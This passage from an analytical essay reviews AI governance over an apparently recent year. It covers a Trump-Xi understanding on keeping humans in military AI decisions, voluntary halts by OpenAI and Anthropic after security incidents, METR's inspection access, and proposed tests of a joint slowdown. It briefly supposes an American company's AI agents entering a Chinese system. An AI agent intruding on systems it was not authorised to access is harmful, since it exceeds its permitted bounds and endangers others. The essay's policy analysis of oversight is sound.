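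Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the agreement is weaker than it sounds. No written statement from the meeting mentions it, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the race for better AI, in which "we must stay ahead".

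Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to allow such talks, but he considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. The American lead may also make a treaty less attractive to China. If both countries kept to a speed limit, the United States would stay as far ahead as before, and Chinese leaders might see little reason to accept second place. They might want access to advanced chips in return, but Washington tightened its restrictions in the week of the summit.

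The two sides scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), and the presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But none of the year's statements, accords or talks legally required any company or government to slow down.

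### A retreat or a beginning

A sceptic would describe the year as a strategic retreat. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it might have become expensive. Companies then stopped work after embarrassing break-ins, fixed the problems and resumed, as any manufacturer would. They asked for coordination they knew the White House was unlikely to provide, which let them appear responsible without slowing down. Altman's pledge on evaluators had already shrunk by November.

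OpenAI lost little by halting, which supports this reading. Its two halts, of two weeks and 11 days, total 25 days, compared with the ten-year delay in Plan A. In May the best open models were about four months behind the leaders, so an 11-day halt would have cut that lead by roughly a tenth. Rivals with closed models were probably less far behind, but even they could hardly have overtaken OpenAI in that time. The halts therefore show that a company will stop when it loses little by stopping and carrying on is plainly dangerous.

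A more hopeful interpretation is that the companies started building what a joint slowdown would need. At the beginning of the year, outsiders knew little about what happened inside the leading laboratories. By the end of November, METR had staff-like access to one of them and an agreement with another. Over a thousand employees had told their governments and one another that they wanted the means to slow down, and American and Chinese officials had begun to discuss AI's risks. OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing while it continued its safety work. The delay could be expensive, although a company that had just had several security failures might have wanted to wait anyway.

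The sceptical reading fits the halts better. Each company stopped alone, after an incident, and decided for itself when to resume. If the leading companies had been ready to slow down together, August would have been a good time to try, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some work and had reasons to distrust their safeguards. The hopeful reading fits the inspection arrangements, which would be worth having even if the companies introduced them partly for show, because METR could embarrass Anthropic by using its right to publish, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

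None of the halts was meant to give society more time to judge what AI invents. OpenAI's September halt must have delayed its best models' work, but only for 11 days and as a side effect. The restricted releases of cybersecurity models came closer to pacing release, and each company made those decisions for itself. The understanding on military decisions limits how governments use AI, but it would not hold back a treatment for ageing or a digital mind.

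### A harder test

A halt would be much better evidence if the companies agreed on it before anything went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic could announce that both will stop training more capable models for six months once AI does a certain share of the research at either company. METR would check from inside both companies that training had stopped and publish its findings. If either company restarted early, or redefined the measure as it approached the limit, the sceptics would be right. It would be impressive if both kept to the halt for the full six months while Meta or a Chinese company closed the gap.

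The first serious incident will provide evidence about whether the two governments could keep a treaty on the pace of AI. If an American company's agents enter a Chinese system, observers could ask how many hours Washington took to use the channel and whether it made the company stop the work responsible. A government that used the channel promptly and stopped the work would have shown that it could restrain its own industry for a rival's benefit, which any such treaty would require.

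Neither test would show whether anyone can pace inventions. That would require a company to hold back a product that is finished, legal, profitable and apparently safe for its buyers, such as a reliable way to edit emotions, because other people have not had time to decide what they think of it. Its rivals would also have to refrain from selling the same thing.
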